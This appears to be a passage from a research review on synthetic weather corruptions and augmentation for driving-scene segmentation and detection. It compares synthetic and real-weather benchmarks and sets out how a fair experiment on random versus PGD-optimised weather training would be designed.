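Synthetic tests would be enough if they ranked networks in the same order as real weather does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues checked this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) for segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They tested each model on ACDC and on the 15 ImageNet-C effects at the middle severity, then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the synthetic scores predicted the real ones perfectly.

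| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 effects | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, is about 75% for snow but 12% for fog. Synthetic frost, which lays a photograph of frost over the picture, predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. One likely reason for synthetic fog's poor result is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance.

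Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests are a reliable substitute on average. That may be true for roughly ranking existing models, but it doesn't carry over to comparing training methods, because none of their models had trained on synthetic weather. Training on synthetic snow could raise a network's synthetic score without improving its score in real snow, and the high correlation for snow would then no longer hold.

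They also found that a model's score on the worst of the 15 effects predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. They looked only for the worst kind of effect and didn't optimise any of the effects against the models, so this result doesn't necessarily favour worst-case methods.

Measures of realism can also give conflicting results. *A-BDD* (2024) added synthetic rain, fog and sun glare to BDD100K pictures and checked them with a classifier trained to recognise the weather in real photographs. At the lowest intensity of one rain effect, the classifier labelled about 10% of the pictures as rain and 46% as fog, but the same pictures were closer to real rain than to real fog on a statistical measure of the distance between sets of images. For each of the three conditions, there was at least one set of synthetic pictures in which the classifier assigned more than 52%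 of the images to the intended condition.

### Evidence that random synthetic weather helps

Training on random or physics-based synthetic weather can improve performance in real bad weather. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reviews several examples, including Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues created by adding fog that thickens with distance. Networks trained on the resulting images became better at segmenting real foggy scenes.

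The review reports a similar result for rain. One project rendered rain with a particle simulation, a trained image generator, and a combination of the two. Training on these images notably improved detection and segmentation in real rainy scenes. The review doesn't give the size of the gain for fog or rain, so we can't tell from it how much further improvement optimised weather could bring.

It also describes a comparison of three ways to create bad-weather training images for detectors on BDD100K. Style transfer, which gives a picture the colours and textures of another, did better on real adverse conditions than hand-written formulas or generative adversarial networks. A study of optimised weather would therefore need to include style transfer among its random methods, because beating only random fog from a simple formula would be a much weaker result.

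Neural networks trained on synthetic haze don't always work well on real haze. Ancuti and colleagues tested seven haze-removal methods, including two such networks, on their outdoor scenes with real haze produced by machines. One network scored highest of the seven on structural similarity to the clear photograph (0.765), and the other scored lowest (0.666). The five other methods, which rely on hand-designed rules, scored between 0.707 and 0.753. Removing haze is a different task from recognising objects through it, but the result shows that performance on real haze can depend a lot on the network's design and training.

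The only adversarial training results on real bad weather found in the search are for the guided edits of Zheng and colleagues. Training on pixel noise often lowers quality on clear images, and Schmalfuss and colleagues give this as one reason to train on random snow instead. It is not yet known whether training on optimised weather has the same drawback on real photographs.

### Real photographs and other plain alternatives

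The most obvious alternative to synthetic weather is real bad weather. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained segmentation models on clear ACDC scenes plus real photographs from one other condition at a time. For rain, snow and night, photographs of the same condition helped most, but for fog, photographs of snow or rain helped more than photographs of fog.

This surprising result suggests that a network needs more than training on foggy images. Photographs of rain and snow also have grey skies, low contrast and wet or partly covered roads, and training on any of these features might help. Optimising only the density and position of synthetic fog would leave them all out.

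The same study repeated the test with synthetic training images, and the pattern was less regular. Combining all of the synthetic weather conditions didn't give the best results, and overfitting was an implausible reason given the scores during training. Adding more kinds of artificial weather therefore won't necessarily help on real roads, whether the settings are random or optimised.

A better network may also bring larger gains than a better augmentation method. Zheng and colleagues trained an older network, PSPNet, and a newer transformer, SegFormer. With the standard recipe, PSPNet scored 69.9% on clear Cityscapes images and SegFormer scored 76.3%. Guided edits added 2.0 points to PSPNet but only 0.03 to SegFormer. A gain that appears only on an older network would be of little use to someone building a system in 2026, but Zheng and colleagues didn't report SegFormer's results on ACDC,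 so the same may not be true in fog or snow.

Large pretrained models complicate the comparison further, because their web training images may already include most of what a weather renderer would add. Training each model with and without synthetic weather would show how much the renderer still contributes.

Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled clear images together with unlabelled photographs of bad weather. For instance, the network can label the foggy photographs itself and then learn from its most confident labels, although any confident mistakes also become training data. This avoids the slow work of labelling those photographs by hand, and it exposes the network to wet roads and real light. For a company that already records its own drives in fog, unlabelled photographs may be cheaper to obtain than thousands of optimised images. But the studies above don't compare domain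 adaptation with optimised weather, so any advantage is unproven.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair experiment would train at least four versions of the same network: on clear images, on random weather, on the worst of several random draws, and on weather optimised with PGD. The worst-of-several version matters because it uses the network's errors without gradients. In the traffic-sign experiment, that version did no better than one trained on a single random draw, so the advantage in rain seems to have depended on the gradient search.

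Every method should use the same weather renderer, but requiring the same range of settings could be unfair. If fog density can be anything up to 0.6, random draws average 0.3, while PGD may push most images close to 0.6. A range that suits one method may therefore be too mild or too severe for the other. A fairer comparison would give each method the same list of possible ranges and the same number of attempts to find the best one.

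**Tuning data.** Researchers should choose the ranges using real photographs, because the best setting for synthetic rain may not be the best for real rain. As with held-out attacks, the final test must stay separate from the tuning data, so its photographs must come from different places and drives.

**Network and training images.** The versions should start from the same weights, use the same proportion of clear images and arrange the images in training batches in the same way. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024), a detector did best on rainy images when each training batch contained a photograph and three altered copies of it. If only one method used this arrangement, it could gain an advantage unrelated to how it chose the weather.

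The experiment could include two models trained with random augmentation, one given as much training computation as the optimised version and one that uses the extra computation for a larger network. If either matches the optimised version on real photographs, there is little reason to use PGD.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' results show how many training runs it might take to tell a real difference from chance. With five runs for each method, they estimated PGD's lead in heavy rain at 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2). They could easily have missed a true lead of 2 points. Halving the width of the interval would take about 20 runs for each method. The test photographs also add uncertainty. Four hundred foggy frames from ten drives contain much less information than 400 frames from separate drives, so the analysis should treat each drive as a unit.

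The main result should be how much more each method gains in bad weather than on clear photographs of the same places. Suppose random training raises the score by 1 point on clear photographs and 6 in fog, while optimised training lowers it by 2 on clear photographs and raises it by 7 in fog. Optimised training does better by this measure, with a difference of 9 points against 5, but many drivers would be better off with random training because most days aren't foggy. A study should therefore report both the clear-weather and bad-weather changes, separately for fog, rain and snow.

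Paired clear and hazy photographs could make the experiment more precise. Ancuti and colleagues took each pair with the same camera settings and in similar light, mostly within minutes, since the haze took only three to five minutes to produce. They worked on cloudy days, in the morning or at sunset. Researchers could label the objects in the clear photograph and use the same labels for the hazy one, even for objects that people can't see through the haze. They could also add synthetic haze to the clear photograph and compare it directly with the real haze.

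Zhai and colleagues did something similar with rain on a very small scale. To imitate their attack, they fixed objects in front of a camera, poured water from a watering can and changed its direction with an electric fan. The same set-up could provide pairs of wet and dry photographs for testing a defence. Neither method reproduces a foggy motorway or a real storm, so the experiment would still need photographs from the road, but the pairs would help explain the result. If optimised training beats random augmentation on synthetic haze but not on real haze in the same scene, the renderer is probably at fault. If it does better on both but not on the road, the cause is more likely to be other changes that come with bad weather, such as darkness or wet surfaces.
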